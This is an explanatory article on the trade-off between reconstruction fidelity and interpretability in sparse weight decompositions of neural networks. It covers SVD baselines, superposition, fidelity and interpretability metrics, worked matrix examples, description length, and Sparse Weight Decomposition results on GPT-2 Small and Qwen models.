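# The trade-off between reconstruction fidelity and interpretability in sparse weight decompositions of neural networks

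## What is a sparse weight decomposition, and how are its accuracy and clarity judged?

A sparse weight decomposition rewrites the weight matrices of a trained neural network (the target model) as a sum of simpler parts (components), in the hope that people can understand them one at a time. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a network's behaviour from its internal computations. The simpler each component has to be, the worse a limited number of them reproduces the target model. Researchers therefore report one set of scores for how closely the components match the target model and another for how readable they are.

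### Weight matrices and rank-one components

A neural network stores most of what it learns in its weight matrices. A weight matrix W is a table of numbers that turns an input vector x into an output vector Wx, where each output number is a weighted sum of all the input numbers. The numbers passing through the network are called its activations. One weight matrix in GPT-2 Small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, maps 3,072 inputs to 768 outputs, so it has about 2.36 million weights.

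A rank-one component is about the simplest matrix that still does something. It is the outer product uvᵀ of two vectors, so the entry in row i and column j is uᵢ times vⱼ. Applied to an input x, it gives u(v·x): the dot product v·x measures how far x points along v, and the output is that multiple of u. In the usual shorthand, the component reads direction v and writes direction u. A decomposition with C components is then

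W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + (the C-th such term)

Many different sums give the same matrix. Take the 2×2 identity matrix, which copies two inputs to two outputs (rows separated by semicolons):

[1 0; 0 1] = [1 0; 0 0] + [0 0; 0 1]

[1 0; 0 1] = [½ ½; ½ ½] + [½ −½; −½ ½]

Both sums are exact, and each uses two rank-one components. Each component in the upper line copies one number, while each component in the lower line mixes both inputs into both outputs, and this mixing cancels only when the two components are added.

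The standard exact method is the singular value decomposition (SVD), which writes W as σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + … + σᵣuᵣvᵣᵀ. The read vectors have length one and are perpendicular to each other, and so are the write vectors. The singular values σ run from largest to smallest, and r is the rank of the matrix, which is at most the length of its shorter side. Keeping only the k largest terms gives the smallest total squared error in the weights that any k rank-one components can achieve, which makes the SVD a natural baseline.

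The SVD is also hard to interpret, because nothing in its construction favours zeros. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, point out that each SVD component involves almost every input and output. For the GPT-2 matrix above, that means 3,072 + 768 = 3,840 nonzero numbers per component. All 768 components together hold about 2.95 million numbers, more than the original matrix. The SVD is also computed from the weights alone, so it ignores how the rest of the network uses the matrix's output.

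### Superposition

An obvious alternative is to describe the network neuron by neuron, where a neuron is a single coordinate of an activation vector. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) accept that such a description is perfectly accurate, but object that it is needlessly long and that its units have mixed meanings. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call a neuron polysemantic if it responds strongly to at least two distinct concepts and changing its activation alters behaviour connected with both.

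The usual explanation is superposition. On this hypothesis, a network represents more features (internal representations of concepts) than it has dimensions by giving them nearly perpendicular directions. For example, two neurons can represent five features whose directions point to the corners of a regular pentagon, with each neuron helping to represent most of the five. Reading along one feature's direction then also picks up cos 72° ≈ 0.31 of each neighbouring feature and cos 144° ≈ −0.81 of each of the other two. This leakage, called interference, is tolerable if the features rarely occur together and a later step removes it. A ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero, removes the −0.81, and a small negative offset added before the ReLU lets it remove the 0.31 as well.

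In 2022, Nelson Elhage and colleagues built toy models of the form x̂ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b), trained to compress many input features into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct them. In the pentagon case, W has two rows and five columns. Its rank is two, so the SVD gives two components, and most features need both. W is also the exact sum of five rank-one components, one per feature, and with these an input with a single active feature needs only one component. Braun and colleagues applied their decomposition method to a toy model of superposition and recovered one component per feature, with a small error. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) therefore allows more components than the rank of the matrix.

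Superposition is less well established in large language models, where Barez and colleagues still class it as a hypothesis. They cite work in which polysemantic neurons arose even though there were enough neurons for every feature, so such neurons alone don't prove superposition.

### Three demands that share the name "sparsity"

Something sparse is mostly zero, but different methods want different things to be zero.

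Connection sparsity means that a component's read and write vectors have few nonzero entries, so the component connects to few inputs and outputs. Yan and colleagues factorise pretrained weights under a fixed budget of K nonzero entries across all components. They report sparsity as s = 1 − K/‖W‖₀, where ‖W‖₀ is the number of nonzero weights in the original matrix. At s = 0.5, the budget for the GPT-2 matrix is about 1.18 million entries. That averages roughly 1,536 connections for each of the 768 components, compared with 3,840 for the SVD. The components are sparse only relative to the SVD's, and still have too many connections to read at a glance.

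Per-input sparsity means that a model needs only a few of its components for any one input, even if it has thousands in total. Bushnaq and colleagues applied adversarial parameter decomposition, a method that looks for components the model can do without on most inputs, to a language model with 67 million parameters. It left 9,972 components in use overall, of which an average of 205, about 2%, mattered at any one token (a word or piece of a word). Per-input sparsity does not require the read and write vectors to contain zeros.

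A one-class component matters for only one class or category of input, such as one digit or one kind of token. A rarely used component isn't necessarily one-class, because it can still do two jobs. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of this in some of their components, which seemed to take part in two unrelated computations, one when the input pointed strongly along the read direction and another when it pointed strongly against it.

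Even when each component has few connections, the network may still need several at once. The two copying components of the identity matrix each have the fewest connections possible, but the network needs both whenever both inputs are nonzero.

### Measures of fidelity

Reconstruction fidelity is how closely the decomposition matches the target model in weights, activations or outputs. Braun and colleagues note that matching the weights is the stricter standard, because different weights can produce the same behaviour. Below, Ŵ is the sum of the components.

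Relative Frobenius error compares the weights directly:

‖W − Ŵ‖ / ‖W‖

‖W‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of W's squared entries. Dropping one of the two copying components from the identity matrix leaves an error of 1/√2 ≈ 0.71.

Activation error compares what the matrices do to real inputs. Let Y hold the outputs of the original matrix over an evaluation set, and Ŷ those of the replacement. Yan and colleagues use the relative mean squared error:

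‖Ŷ − Y‖² / ‖Y‖²

Activation error is a squared ratio and Frobenius error isn't, so they can't be compared directly until one is converted. A squared error of 0.10, for example, corresponds to 0.32 unsquared. More importantly, Frobenius error treats every input direction alike, while activation error weights each direction by how strongly the model's real inputs point along it. If the second input to the identity matrix is always zero, dropping the second copying component still gives a Frobenius error of 0.71 but an activation error of zero.

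Two results suggest that weight error alone is a poor guide to a network's behaviour. Yan and colleagues factorised the GPT-2 matrix twice at s = 0.75, once to match the weights and once to match the outputs on sample text. The version fitted to the weights had the lower Frobenius error, 0.366 against 0.415, but the version fitted to the outputs predicted text better under heavy sparsification. *Distribution-Aware Tensor Decomposition for Compression of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) reports something similar for one layer of an image classifier, ResNet18, compressed to a range of sizes. Error weighted by the data fell quickly until accuracy levelled off, whereas Frobenius error declined smoothly and did not indicate where accuracy would recover. This second result covers only one layer of one network, and the data-weighted error was itself erratic at the smallest sizes.

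Cross-entropy increase moves to the output of a language model. Cross-entropy is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and its unit is the nat. The increase is then:

cross-entropy with the decomposition − cross-entropy of the target model

The target model of Bushnaq and colleagues has a cross-entropy loss of 2.71 nats. With every component on, the decomposition has a loss of 2.72. For each input, every component gets a causal importance, a learned score from 0 to 1 for how much the model's output on that input depends on the component. With only the components above 0.5 on, the loss is 3.02. That is 0.31 nats more than the target model's loss, so the geometric mean probability of the correct token is about 27% lower (e^(−0.31) ≈ 0.73).

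KL divergence compares the two models with each other instead of with the text. If the target model gives probability p to each possible next token and the decomposition gives q, the divergence at that position is

Σ p ln(p/q)

summed over all tokens, and researchers then average over positions. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Suppose there are two possible tokens, which the target model rates 0.5 and 0.5 and the decomposition 0.9 and 0.1. The divergence is 0.51. Yet if the first token happens to be the right one, cross-entropy improves, from 0.69 to 0.11. A replacement can thus differ from the target model and show no cross-entropy increase. In one test on Qwen3.5-27B, a model with 27 billion parameters, the replacement by Yan and colleagues scored 0.0004 nats better than the original, which is presumably luck.

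Pretraining compute recovered expresses a decomposition's cross-entropy loss as a share of the target model's training compute. It is the compute the target model had used when it had the same loss, divided by the total used in training. In the model of Bushnaq and colleagues, a loss of 2.72 corresponds to 82.4% and a loss of 3.02 to only 8.0%. Loss falls very slowly late in training, so a difference of 0.01 nats can correspond to a lot of compute. The measure makes small increases in loss visible, but few papers report it. Comparing it across models also assumes that their developers used compute about equally well.

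Perfect fidelity is easy to get, because counting the whole target model as a single component makes every error above zero. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore treat good reconstruction as necessary but not sufficient.

### Stand-ins for interpretability

Nobody has a direct measure of whether a person understands a component. The scores in use are all proxies, and each can look good for reasons that have little to do with understanding.

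Circuit size is the proxy closest to an explanation of behaviour. A circuit is a small set of units that is enough to reproduce one behaviour and whose removal destroys it. Yan and colleagues rank components by their estimated contribution to a task, such as choosing the right gendered pronoun, then keep the top k and hold every other component at its average activation. The task score is the gap between the model's scores for right and wrong answers. Sufficiency is the task score with only the chosen components active, divided by the task score with all components active. Necessity is the drop in the task score when the chosen components are held at their average instead.

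Circuit size is then either the number of components or the number of their nonzero connections. The choice matters because forty SVD components of the GPT-2 matrix have 153,600 connections, as many as a hundred components of the s = 0.5 factorisation. Yan and colleagues score each circuit against its own replacement model, so they mostly compare replacements whose cross-entropies are within 0.001 nats of each other. They also warn that their circuits are not unique and can change with the procedure.

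Per-input sparsity is measured by the number of components active on an input, and lower is supposedly better. Counting them requires a threshold for "active" and a rule for comparing unlike units. When Bushnaq and colleagues compared their components with transcoders (wider, sparsely active networks trained to imitate a layer), they counted in three ways, including by total active parameters, to check that the result didn't depend on the choice. A more serious problem is that a transcoder with enough units could in principle assign a separate one to every training example. It would then have one active unit per input but explain nothing. Braun and colleagues likewise doubt that sparsity, pushed to the limit, is a sound proxy for interpretability.

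Class purity applies where inputs carry labels. Take the k inputs that activate a component most strongly and compute

(number of those inputs in their commonest class) / k

Hamreras, Singh and Orus (2025), in *Tensorization is a powerful but underexplored tool for compression and interpretability*, used k = 100 on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Their units were 32 internal channels created by splitting a layer into a chain of smaller arrays. For each channel, they scored the 100 highest and the 100 lowest activations separately and kept the better score. The average was 0.83, compared with a little above 0.1 for a channel with no preference.

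That figure overstates how pure the channels are. The test set has about a thousand images of each digit, so 100 images show only the extreme end of a channel's behaviour. Purity fell as Hamreras and colleagues raised k, and they note that small samples tend to look purer. The figure also counts only the purer end of each channel, so it hides lower scores at the other end. One channel scored 1.00 at its lowest activations and 0.63 at its highest.

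Intruder detection is a test of interpretability that needs no labels. In the version from *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025), a judge sees five short passages of text, four of which activate a given unit, and has to pick the one that doesn't. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. The units came from sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activations, rather than its weights, into many rarely active features. On 56 of these units, human judges (the two researchers themselves) averaged 65%, rising to 78% on the passages with the strongest activations. A language model's scores correlated with the human scores at 0.85, which is the justification for using it as a cheap substitute for human judges.

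Bushnaq and colleagues adapted the test to weight components, using causal importance instead of activation strength. Scores rose sharply once they ignored importances below 0.1, so this proxy depends on a threshold as well. It also covers only half of what a component does, because a judge can spot the intruder by recognising what triggers the component without knowing what the component writes or how the rest of the network uses that output.

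## Why do cleaner components reconstruct the weights less accurately?

For a given number of rank-one components, the SVD has the smallest possible squared error in the weights. A rule that makes components easier to read, such as allowing each only a few connections, only removes possible decompositions, so the best one left can match the SVD's error but not beat it. How much error the rule adds depends on the number of components allowed, and with enough components it adds none.

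### The smallest possible error

The result about the SVD is known as the Eckart–Young theorem. Eckart and Young (1936), in *The Approximation of One Matrix by Another of Lower Rank*, had psychological testing in mind, where a table of many people's scores on many tests might come down to a few underlying factors. They proved that the truncated SVD, which keeps only the k largest singular values, is the closest matrix of rank k. The remaining error is the sum of the squares of the dropped singular values:

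smallest squared error = σₖ₊₁² + σₖ₊₂² + … + σᵣ²

Musco (2018), in *Low Rank Approximation and the Singular Value Decomposition*, gives a short proof. Fix k perpendicular write directions of length one. The best approximation projects W onto them, and by Pythagoras' theorem the squared error is ‖W‖² minus the squared norm of the projection. That squared norm is a weighted sum of the squared singular values:

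q₁σ₁² + q₂σ₂² + … + qᵣσᵣ²

Each weight q lies between 0 and 1, and the weights add up to at most k. The weighted sum is therefore largest when the k largest singular values get a weight of 1 and the others get 0, as in the truncated SVD.

A constraint on the components limits which matrices k rank-one components can add up to. The lowest error within this subset is never below the lowest error among all the matrices that k unconstrained rank-one components can form. This holds for any measure of error, including activation error and cross-entropy, although for those two measures the best unconstrained matrix is generally not the truncated SVD of W.

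It also describes the best decomposition that exists, which an optimiser may not find. Yan and colleagues note that choosing the best sparse factors is NP-hard, so nobody can expect an exact solution for a large matrix. They use a heuristic, so the errors they measure include any extra error from not finding the best factors.

### A worked example

Suppose the last layer of a classifier has two classes (rows) and two input features (columns):

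W = [3 1; 1 3]

The squared entries add up to 20, which is the squared error of a decomposition with no components. The singular values are 4 and 2, and their squares also add up to 20. The most accurate single component is [2 2; 2 2], with a squared error of 4.

That component is accurate but useless for classification, because it always gives both classes the same score. Only the second SVD component, [1 −1; −1 1], separates the classes, and it accounts for just a fifth of the squared norm.

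Now let each component write to only one class. A single one-class component can reproduce one row, which leaves an error of 10. Two of them are exact:

[3 1; 1 3] = [3 1; 0 0] + [0 0; 1 3]

Suppose the components must also be local, here meaning that each reads only one feature. Each can then hold only one weight. The best two keep the diagonal, [3 0; 0 3], and leave a squared error of 2 out of 20, or a relative Frobenius error of √(2/20) ≈ 0.32. (Keeping the missing part, [0 1; 1 0], as a residual term would make the sum exact.) The smallest squared errors are:

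| Number of components | Any rank-one | One-class | One-class and local |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 10 | 11 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each extra rule keeps or raises the error along a row, and each extra component keeps or lowers it down a column.

### The role of the budget

Four local components reproduce W exactly, and each is as simple as a component can be, but together they only list the original weights one entry at a time. Any matrix can be split this way. The GPT-2 matrix described earlier would need about 2.36 million local components, or 768 components that each write to one output. Those 768 would describe the matrix neuron by neuron, with the mixed meanings that decomposition is supposed to remove.

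The trade-off is therefore among fidelity, the simplicity of each part and the number of parts. A decomposition can easily achieve any two by giving up the third. Treating the whole model as a single component is exact, but that component is as complicated as the model. Treating each weight as its own component is also exact, and each component is simple, but there are millions of them, far too many to learn anything from. Braun and colleagues built their method around three similar criteria, which they call faithfulness, simplicity and minimality. Their minimality is based on the number of components needed for one input, so it allows a large total.

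Single weights can sometimes be informative. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) studies language models whose training forced most weights to zero. It uses the raw weights themselves as the candidate units of explanation, with no decomposition step. The objection to listing weights one by one applies to ordinary dense networks, where a single weight usually takes part in many computations.

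Whether sparse components are less accurate also depends on what the comparison holds equal. Yan and colleagues limit the total number of nonzero entries in the read and write vectors, not the number of components. One unrestricted component of W has four nonzero entries, two for reading and two for writing, and leaves an error of 4. Two local components also have four between them but leave an error of 2, so they are more accurate on this budget. This is consistent with Eckart–Young, which compares decompositions with the same number of components.

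Yan and colleagues observe that a limited number of nonzero entries generally can't preserve what the weight matrix W does to every input direction equally well. Their default method therefore puts more of the error in directions that the model's activations rarely take.

### Shrinkage and refitting

The way an optimiser enforces sparsity can add an error of its own. A common choice is an L1 penalty, which charges for the absolute size of each number. Let M be the approximation to W, with each nonzero entry counting as one local component, and minimise

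½‖W − M‖² + λ(|M₁₁| + |M₁₂| + |M₂₁| + |M₂₂|)

with λ = 1. Each entry is a separate problem. For a weight of 3, the function to minimise is ½(3 − m)² + m. Its slope is m − 2, so the minimum is at m = 2. For a weight of 1, the function is ½(1 − m)² + m, whose slope for positive m is just m, so the minimum is at zero. In general, every weight moves towards zero by λ and stops if it gets there. This operation is called soft thresholding.

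The result is [2 0; 0 2], with a squared error of 4. Half of that error comes from deleting two weights, and the other half comes from shrinkage, because the penalty also reduces the two remaining weights from 3 to 2. Shrinkage doesn't improve interpretability, since a component with weight 2 is no simpler than the same component with weight 3.

Refitting removes the shrinkage by keeping the zeros fixed, dropping the penalty and fitting the surviving weights again. These weights return to 3, and the error falls to 2 with the same two components. Minimising the penalised objective would never lead to this correction, because its value is 6 for the shrunken matrix, 7 for the refitted one and 8 for the exact one (lower is better).

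Hard thresholding avoids this shrinkage by keeping the largest entries unchanged and setting the rest to zero. With room for two entries, it gives [3 0; 0 3] directly. Yan and colleagues use hard thresholding inside their solver, which improves the read vectors and write vectors in turn. They then freeze the zeros and refit the surviving entries of the write vectors to match the layer's outputs. (Fine-tuning a whole model with its zeros frozen extends the same idea.)

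When inputs are correlated, refitting the surviving weights to the layer's outputs can partly compensate for the deleted weights as well as undo shrinkage. Suppose the two features in the example have mean zero, variance one and a correlation of 0.5. Raising the diagonal weights from 3 to 3.5 then reduces the expected squared error in each class's score from 1 to 0.75, but increases the squared error in the weights from 2 to 2.5.

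A similar problem arises when features are read out in networks with superposition. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that a nonlinear readout suppresses interference but also shrinks the values it should preserve. In the pentagon example, the offset that removes the leakage of 0.31 also lowers the active feature's reading from 1 to 0.69.

### Picking a point on the Pareto frontier

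A decomposition is on the Pareto frontier if no other is at least as good on every score and better on one. For W, with the number of nonzero entries as one score and the squared error as the other, the frontier is:

| Nonzero entries in read and write vectors | Smallest squared error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20 |
| 2 | 11 |
| 3 | 10 |
| 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 |

The best unrestricted single component has four entries and leaves an error of 4, so it is not on this frontier. It would be on the frontier if the first score were the number of components.

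With a hard limit of four entries, the best choice is the diagonal. Another option is to add a fixed penalty for each entry to the squared error and minimise the total. With a penalty of 2 per entry, the diagonal's total is 2 + 8 = 10, compared with 12 for the exact version. The diagonal is the best choice for any penalty between 1 and 4.5. Below 1, the exact version is best, and above 4.5, it is best to have no components.

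No penalty strength selects the three-entry point. The third entry reduces the error by only 1, while the third and fourth together reduce it by 9, so any penalty low enough to admit the third entry also admits the fourth. A researcher who tries many penalty strengths can therefore miss parts of the frontier that a hard limit on the number of entries would find, and a small change in the penalty can cause a large jump along the frontier.

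Real methods are similarly sensitive. Bushnaq and colleagues report that too strong a penalty on causal importance gives collapsed decompositions that reconstruct the model poorly, while too weak a penalty leaves too many components active at once. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), which describes a predecessor of their method, explains that researchers assign a number to how much each property matters and minimise the weighted total. Researchers have to choose these numbers, and the frontier shows only what they give up with each choice. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest training one decomposition to cover a range of choices, from a short, rough account of an input to a long, accurate one, but they have not yet built it.

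### Counting bits

Description length puts simplicity and accuracy in the same unit. The minimum description length principle prefers the explanation that lets someone transmit the data in the fewest bits, including the bits for the explanation itself. For a weight matrix, the total is

bits for the parts + bits for correcting their errors

An extra component is worthwhile if it saves more bits in corrections than it takes to specify.

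To try this on W, suppose we encode each nonzero entry in 1 nat (about 1.44 bits) and the errors with a code designed for a normal distribution with variance one. Corrections then take half the squared error in nats, plus a constant that is the same for every option. Leaving out the constant, the diagonal gives the shortest description, at 4 + 1 = 5 nats. The best single component needs 4 + 2 = 6, the two full rows 6 + 0 = 6, and the four separate weights 8 + 0 = 8.

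A stricter standard of accuracy changes the answer. If we design the code for errors half as large, corrections take four times as many nats. The diagonal then takes 4 + 4 = 8 nats, so the two exact rows are the shorter description at 6. When we use description length, we still have to decide how much accuracy matters, but we do so explicitly by choosing the error size.

Braun and colleagues derive a formula for the components active on a single input. If there are C components to choose from, it takes log₂ C bits to identify each active one, plus α bits per unit of its rank to give its strength:

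bits for one input = sum over active components of (log₂ C + α × rank)

In the language model of Bushnaq and colleagues, about 205 of 9,972 rank-one components matter at each token. With α set to 8 for illustration, the formula gives 205 × (13.3 + 8), or about 4,400 bits. Listing the strengths of all 9,972 components would take about 80,000 bits.

The value of α controls how finely the method splits the model. Two rank-one components that are always active together take fewer bits to describe as one rank-two component, because they share an identifier. If they are often active separately, merging them wastes α bits each time only one is needed. At α = 0 everything merges back into the original model, and as α grows without limit every component becomes rank one. The formula leaves out the errors, so Braun and colleagues add a separate loss for the mismatch in the weights.

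Bushnaq and colleagues argue that the penalty should also depend on how often a component is used, because errors in a frequently used component do more damage, so its numbers need to be more precise. They also concede the more basic problem that a short description of the weights used on an input isn't necessarily a short description of the computation. They know of no general measure of how simple a component's computation is.

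The evidence that short descriptions are easier to understand comes mostly from work on activations. *Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) compared sparse autoencoders of different sizes that reconstructed handwritten digits with the same error. Narrow autoencoders with many active features learned small fragments of digits, while very wide ones with few active features learned something close to whole digits from the training set. The autoencoder with the shortest description was between these extremes, and its features looked like pen strokes that several digits could share. This result is encouraging, but it comes from one small dataset, and the researchers themselves judged which features were meaningful.

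They also estimated description lengths for GPT-2. An autoencoder with 65 of 25,000 features active needs about 1,405 bits per token, compared with 5,376 for the raw activations. They report 13,993 bits for an extreme dictionary with a separate entry for every possible 128-token sequence. That seems to be an arithmetic error, because their formula adds the 7 bits for the feature's strength to the roughly 1,999 bits for its index, which gives about 2,006. The autoencoder still has the shortest description, although it captures only 93% of the variance and the other two are exact. The totals also leave out the dictionary itself, which would be astronomically large in the extreme case.

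*Structuring Sparsity* (2026) compares ordinary sparse autoencoders, which can activate any combination of features, with a version that must activate them in fixed blocks. The ordinary version is less constrained, so it has an advantage when reconstructions are compared at the same number of active features. The paper therefore compares how many bits each version needs to reach a fixed error. Descriptions were shortest with blocks of two to four features, largely because identifying a few blocks takes fewer bits than identifying many separate features. A constraint can thus raise the error for a given number of active features and still shorten the description.

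### Why superposition needs more parts

Superposition widens the gap between the number of components needed for accuracy and the number needed for clarity. In the pentagon example, two SVD components are enough to reconstruct the matrix accurately, but giving each feature its own component takes five. If each feature's direction has length one, the squared entries of the matrix add up to 5, and two one-feature components leave a squared error of 3. A decomposition limited to two components must therefore either mix features or drop some.

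A method that allows more components than the matrix's rank, as Bushnaq and colleagues' does, may not use them. They describe a theoretical network with 64 small circuits in layers 21 neurons wide, where only one circuit is active at a time. The circuits come in groups of eight that share their input or output neurons, so the weights of each group add up to a rank-one matrix. Eight components reproduce all 64 circuits exactly, and any input needs only one of them. Splitting the eight further wouldn't lower a penalty on the number of active components, even though each one combines eight different circuits.

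To counter this, Bushnaq and colleagues add a penalty that is larger for one component active on half of all inputs than for two components active on a quarter each. They decomposed their language model with 38,912 components available, of which the 9,972 mentioned above stayed in use. The 24 decomposed matrices each have a shorter side of 768, so their ranks could add up to as much as 18,432. The number of components in use was only about half of that. The model may compute less in superposition than the theory allows, or the method may still be merging separate computations, as the components with two unrelated functions suggest.

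## What does it cost to give each component few connections?

Sparse Weight Decomposition, the method of Yan and colleagues, caps the number of nonzero entries in the components, so its errors directly measure the fidelity lost to connection sparsity. Replacing one matrix in GPT-2 Small raises cross-entropy by 0.0009 nats at a sparsity of 0.5 and by 0.0083 at 0.75. Replacing all 48 matrices in the body of the model raises it by about 0.6 nats, which falls to 0.15 after further training.

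GPT-2 Small is a stack of 12 layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. Each part has two weight matrices, for a total of 48. The 3,072-to-768 matrix from the earlier sections is the second MLP matrix of layer 8.

### Two sparse factors

Yan and colleagues write an input as a row vector h, so the matrix's output is hW. They approximate W by a product of two sparse matrices:

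W ≈ AB, with ‖A‖₀ + ‖B‖₀ ≤ K

Column i of A is the read vector of component i, and row i of B is its write vector. The number of components equals the length of W's shorter side, which is 768 for the GPT-2 matrix.

The two factors don't share the budget K evenly. A quarter of the entries in B can be nonzero, so the average component writes to 192 of the 768 outputs, and A gets the rest of the budget. The average component therefore reads 1,344 of the 3,072 inputs at s = 0.5 and 576 at s = 0.75. (The download page for the finished factors, *Sparse Weight Decomposition Checkpoints*, describes s = 0.5 as half of all factor entries being zero. By the definition in the paper, it is 60% for this matrix.)

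The best factors are those with the smallest expected squared error in the output:

E‖hW − hAB‖² = trace[(W − AB)ᵀ G (W − AB)], where G = E[hᵀh]

G is the Gram matrix of the inputs. Its diagonal holds the mean square of each input, and its other entries hold the average product of each pair. Estimating G, which Yan and colleagues call calibration, takes only a sample of text and no training. If we replace G with the identity matrix, the expression becomes the ordinary squared error in the weights. This gives a data-free version of the method, which needs only W.

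The choice of G can change which weights are kept. Suppose an output is a weighted sum of two uncorrelated inputs, with weights 3 and 1, and only one weight can be kept. The data-free version keeps the weight of 3, because deleting the weight of 1 gives a squared weight error of 1 instead of 9. The calibrated version also takes the size of the inputs into account. If the first input has a mean square of 0.04 and the second has a mean square of 4, deleting the weight of 3 adds 9 × 0.04 = 0.36 to the output error, while deleting the weight of 1 adds 4, so the calibrated version keeps the weight of 1.

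### The solver

The solver comes from compression research. *Two Sparse Matrices Are Better Than One* (Boža and Macko, 2024) introduced Double Sparse Factorization, which stores each weight matrix as a product of two sparse ones to shrink the network. Yan and colleagues use the same product but treat the coordinates between the two factors as units that a researcher can score and switch off.

For the GPT-2 matrix, the solver starts with B as the identity matrix and A as a copy of W, rescaled by the typical size of each input and with its smallest entries removed. At this starting point, each component writes to a single output, so the decomposition is the output-by-output description from the previous section with many weights deleted.

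The solver next improves one factor while holding the other fixed, then swaps them, for 40 rounds on GPT-2 and 8 on the larger models. Each improvement uses the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), which splits a constrained problem into easier steps. It keeps an unrestricted copy X of the factor, a sparse copy Z, and a running total U of the difference between them. One pass has three steps:

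1. Least squares: choose X to minimise the reconstruction error plus (ρ/2)‖X − Z + U‖². The second term pulls X towards the sparse copy, and ρ sets how strongly.
2. Hard thresholding: set Z to X + U, keep the largest entries that the budget allows, and set the others to zero.
3. Dual update: add X − Z to U. If the two copies keep disagreeing about an entry, the disagreement builds up in U and affects the next pass.

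Each improvement takes five passes. The first two select which entries to keep, and the other three adjust only the values of those entries. Early rounds begin with a very small ρ, which lets the solver move further from its starting point. After the last round, 20 more passes refit the kept entries of one factor.

This procedure may not find the best factors. *Addition is almost all you need* (2025), which adapts it to another kind of factor, points out that ADMM provably converges only for convex problems. A cap on nonzero entries isn't convex, because the average of two matrices with K nonzero entries each can have up to 2K.

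### One matrix at a time

Yan and colleagues first replaced a single MLP matrix in each of five models: GPT-2 Small, three sizes of Qwen2.5 and Qwen3.5-27B. They fitted the factors to FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, and measured the loss on other pages from the same collection. The cross-entropy increases, in nats, were:

| Model | s = 0.5 | Tokens used | s = 0.75 | Tokens used |
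|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.0009 | 16,384 | 0.0083 | 16,384 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.0012 | 1,024 | 0.0050 | 1.05 million |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.0007 | 1,024 | 0.0012 | 1.05 million |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.0007 | 2,048 | 0.0006 | 1.05 million |
| Qwen3.5-27B | −0.0004 | 2,048 | −0.0004 | 1.05 million |

On GPT-2, halving the number of connections by raising s from 0.5 to 0.75 made the increase in loss about nine times as large. Even so, the larger increase lowers the typical probability of the correct token by less than 1%. The Qwen rows understate the difference between the two settings because the sparser factors had 500 to 1,000 times as much data, and the amount of data matters at high sparsity. When Yan and colleagues replaced both MLP matrices in layer 8 of GPT-2 at s = 0.75, loss rose by 0.0205 nats with 16,384 tokens, while *Sparse Weight Decomposition Checkpoints* lists an increase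 of 0.0155 nats with 1.05 million.

Fidelity also seems to drop less in larger models, but one matrix is a smaller share of a larger model, so these figures don't show that a large model as a whole is easier to make sparse.

The loss in accuracy comes with smaller circuits. Yan and colleagues extracted circuits from GPT-2 for four tasks: completing a span of years with a later year (greater-than), naming the person who receives something (indirect object identification), predicting the next argument name in a Python function's documentation (docstring), and choosing a pronoun of the right gender. The s = 0.75 components needed fewer connections than the s = 0.5 components to keep the same share of the task score, or to cause the same drop in score when ablated.

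With data-free factors at s = 0.375, three components were enough to keep 96% of the score on the docstring task, while the greater-than task took 256 components to keep 99%. The three docstring components may compute what the task needs from this matrix, or the task may barely depend on the matrix, since the other 47 matrices run as usual in these tests. Three components of average size at this sparsity would also have about 5,800 connections in total, which is still a lot to read.

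### When weight error and behaviour disagree

The mismatch between weight error and behaviour described earlier extends beyond s = 0.75. Yan and colleagues tried seven sparsity levels from 0.125 to 0.875. The data-free factors were closer to the original weights at every level, but the calibrated factors gave lower cross-entropy under heavy sparsity.

Which version is better depends on the purpose. A researcher who wants to explain the model's behaviour on text similar to FineWeb-Edu should prefer the calibrated factors. But calibration saves entries by being less accurate on inputs that are rare in that collection. If an unusual prompt triggers a behaviour that matters for safety, the calibrated factors may reproduce it badly, and an average loss on more FineWeb-Edu pages wouldn't reveal the problem. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that a matched cross-entropy can't guarantee agreement on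 every input, and that their circuits may miss rare cases.

Because the data-free version needs only the current weights, a researcher could also apply it at every step of training to watch circuits form. Yan and colleagues suggest this but have not tried it.

### Replacing all 48 matrices

Small errors add up across layers. Yan and colleagues factorised all 48 matrices of GPT-2 Small using 26.8 million nonzero entries in total, compared with 84.9 million original weights, a sparsity of about 0.68. The squared error in the output of the first attention matrix was below 4% in every layer, and for the second it peaked at about 6%, but the cross-entropy loss of the whole model rose to 3.90.

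They then trained the remaining nonzero entries on next-token prediction while keeping every zero at zero, which they call fixed-support fine-tuning. This used 16.4 million tokens and lowered the loss to 3.44. A model they trained to be sparse from the start, following *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), reached 3.45 with the same number of nonzero weights.

The original GPT-2 is the more important comparison. Yan and colleagues show its loss only as a line on a graph, but *Sparse Weight Decomposition Checkpoints* reports that the fine-tuned version's loss is 0.151 nats higher, which implies that the original's is about 3.29. The description of another small model, *gpt2-124m-fineweb*, also gives roughly 3.29 for OpenAI's GPT-2 on FineWeb-Edu text.

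| Version of GPT-2 Small | Loss (nats) | Above the original |
|---|---|---|
| Original | about 3.29 | – |
| Sparse factors | 3.90 | about 0.61 |
| Sparse factors after fine-tuning | 3.44 | about 0.15 |

Before fine-tuning, the typical probability of the correct token is about 46% lower than in the original model. Fine-tuning recovers most of that drop, leaving the probability about 14% lower.

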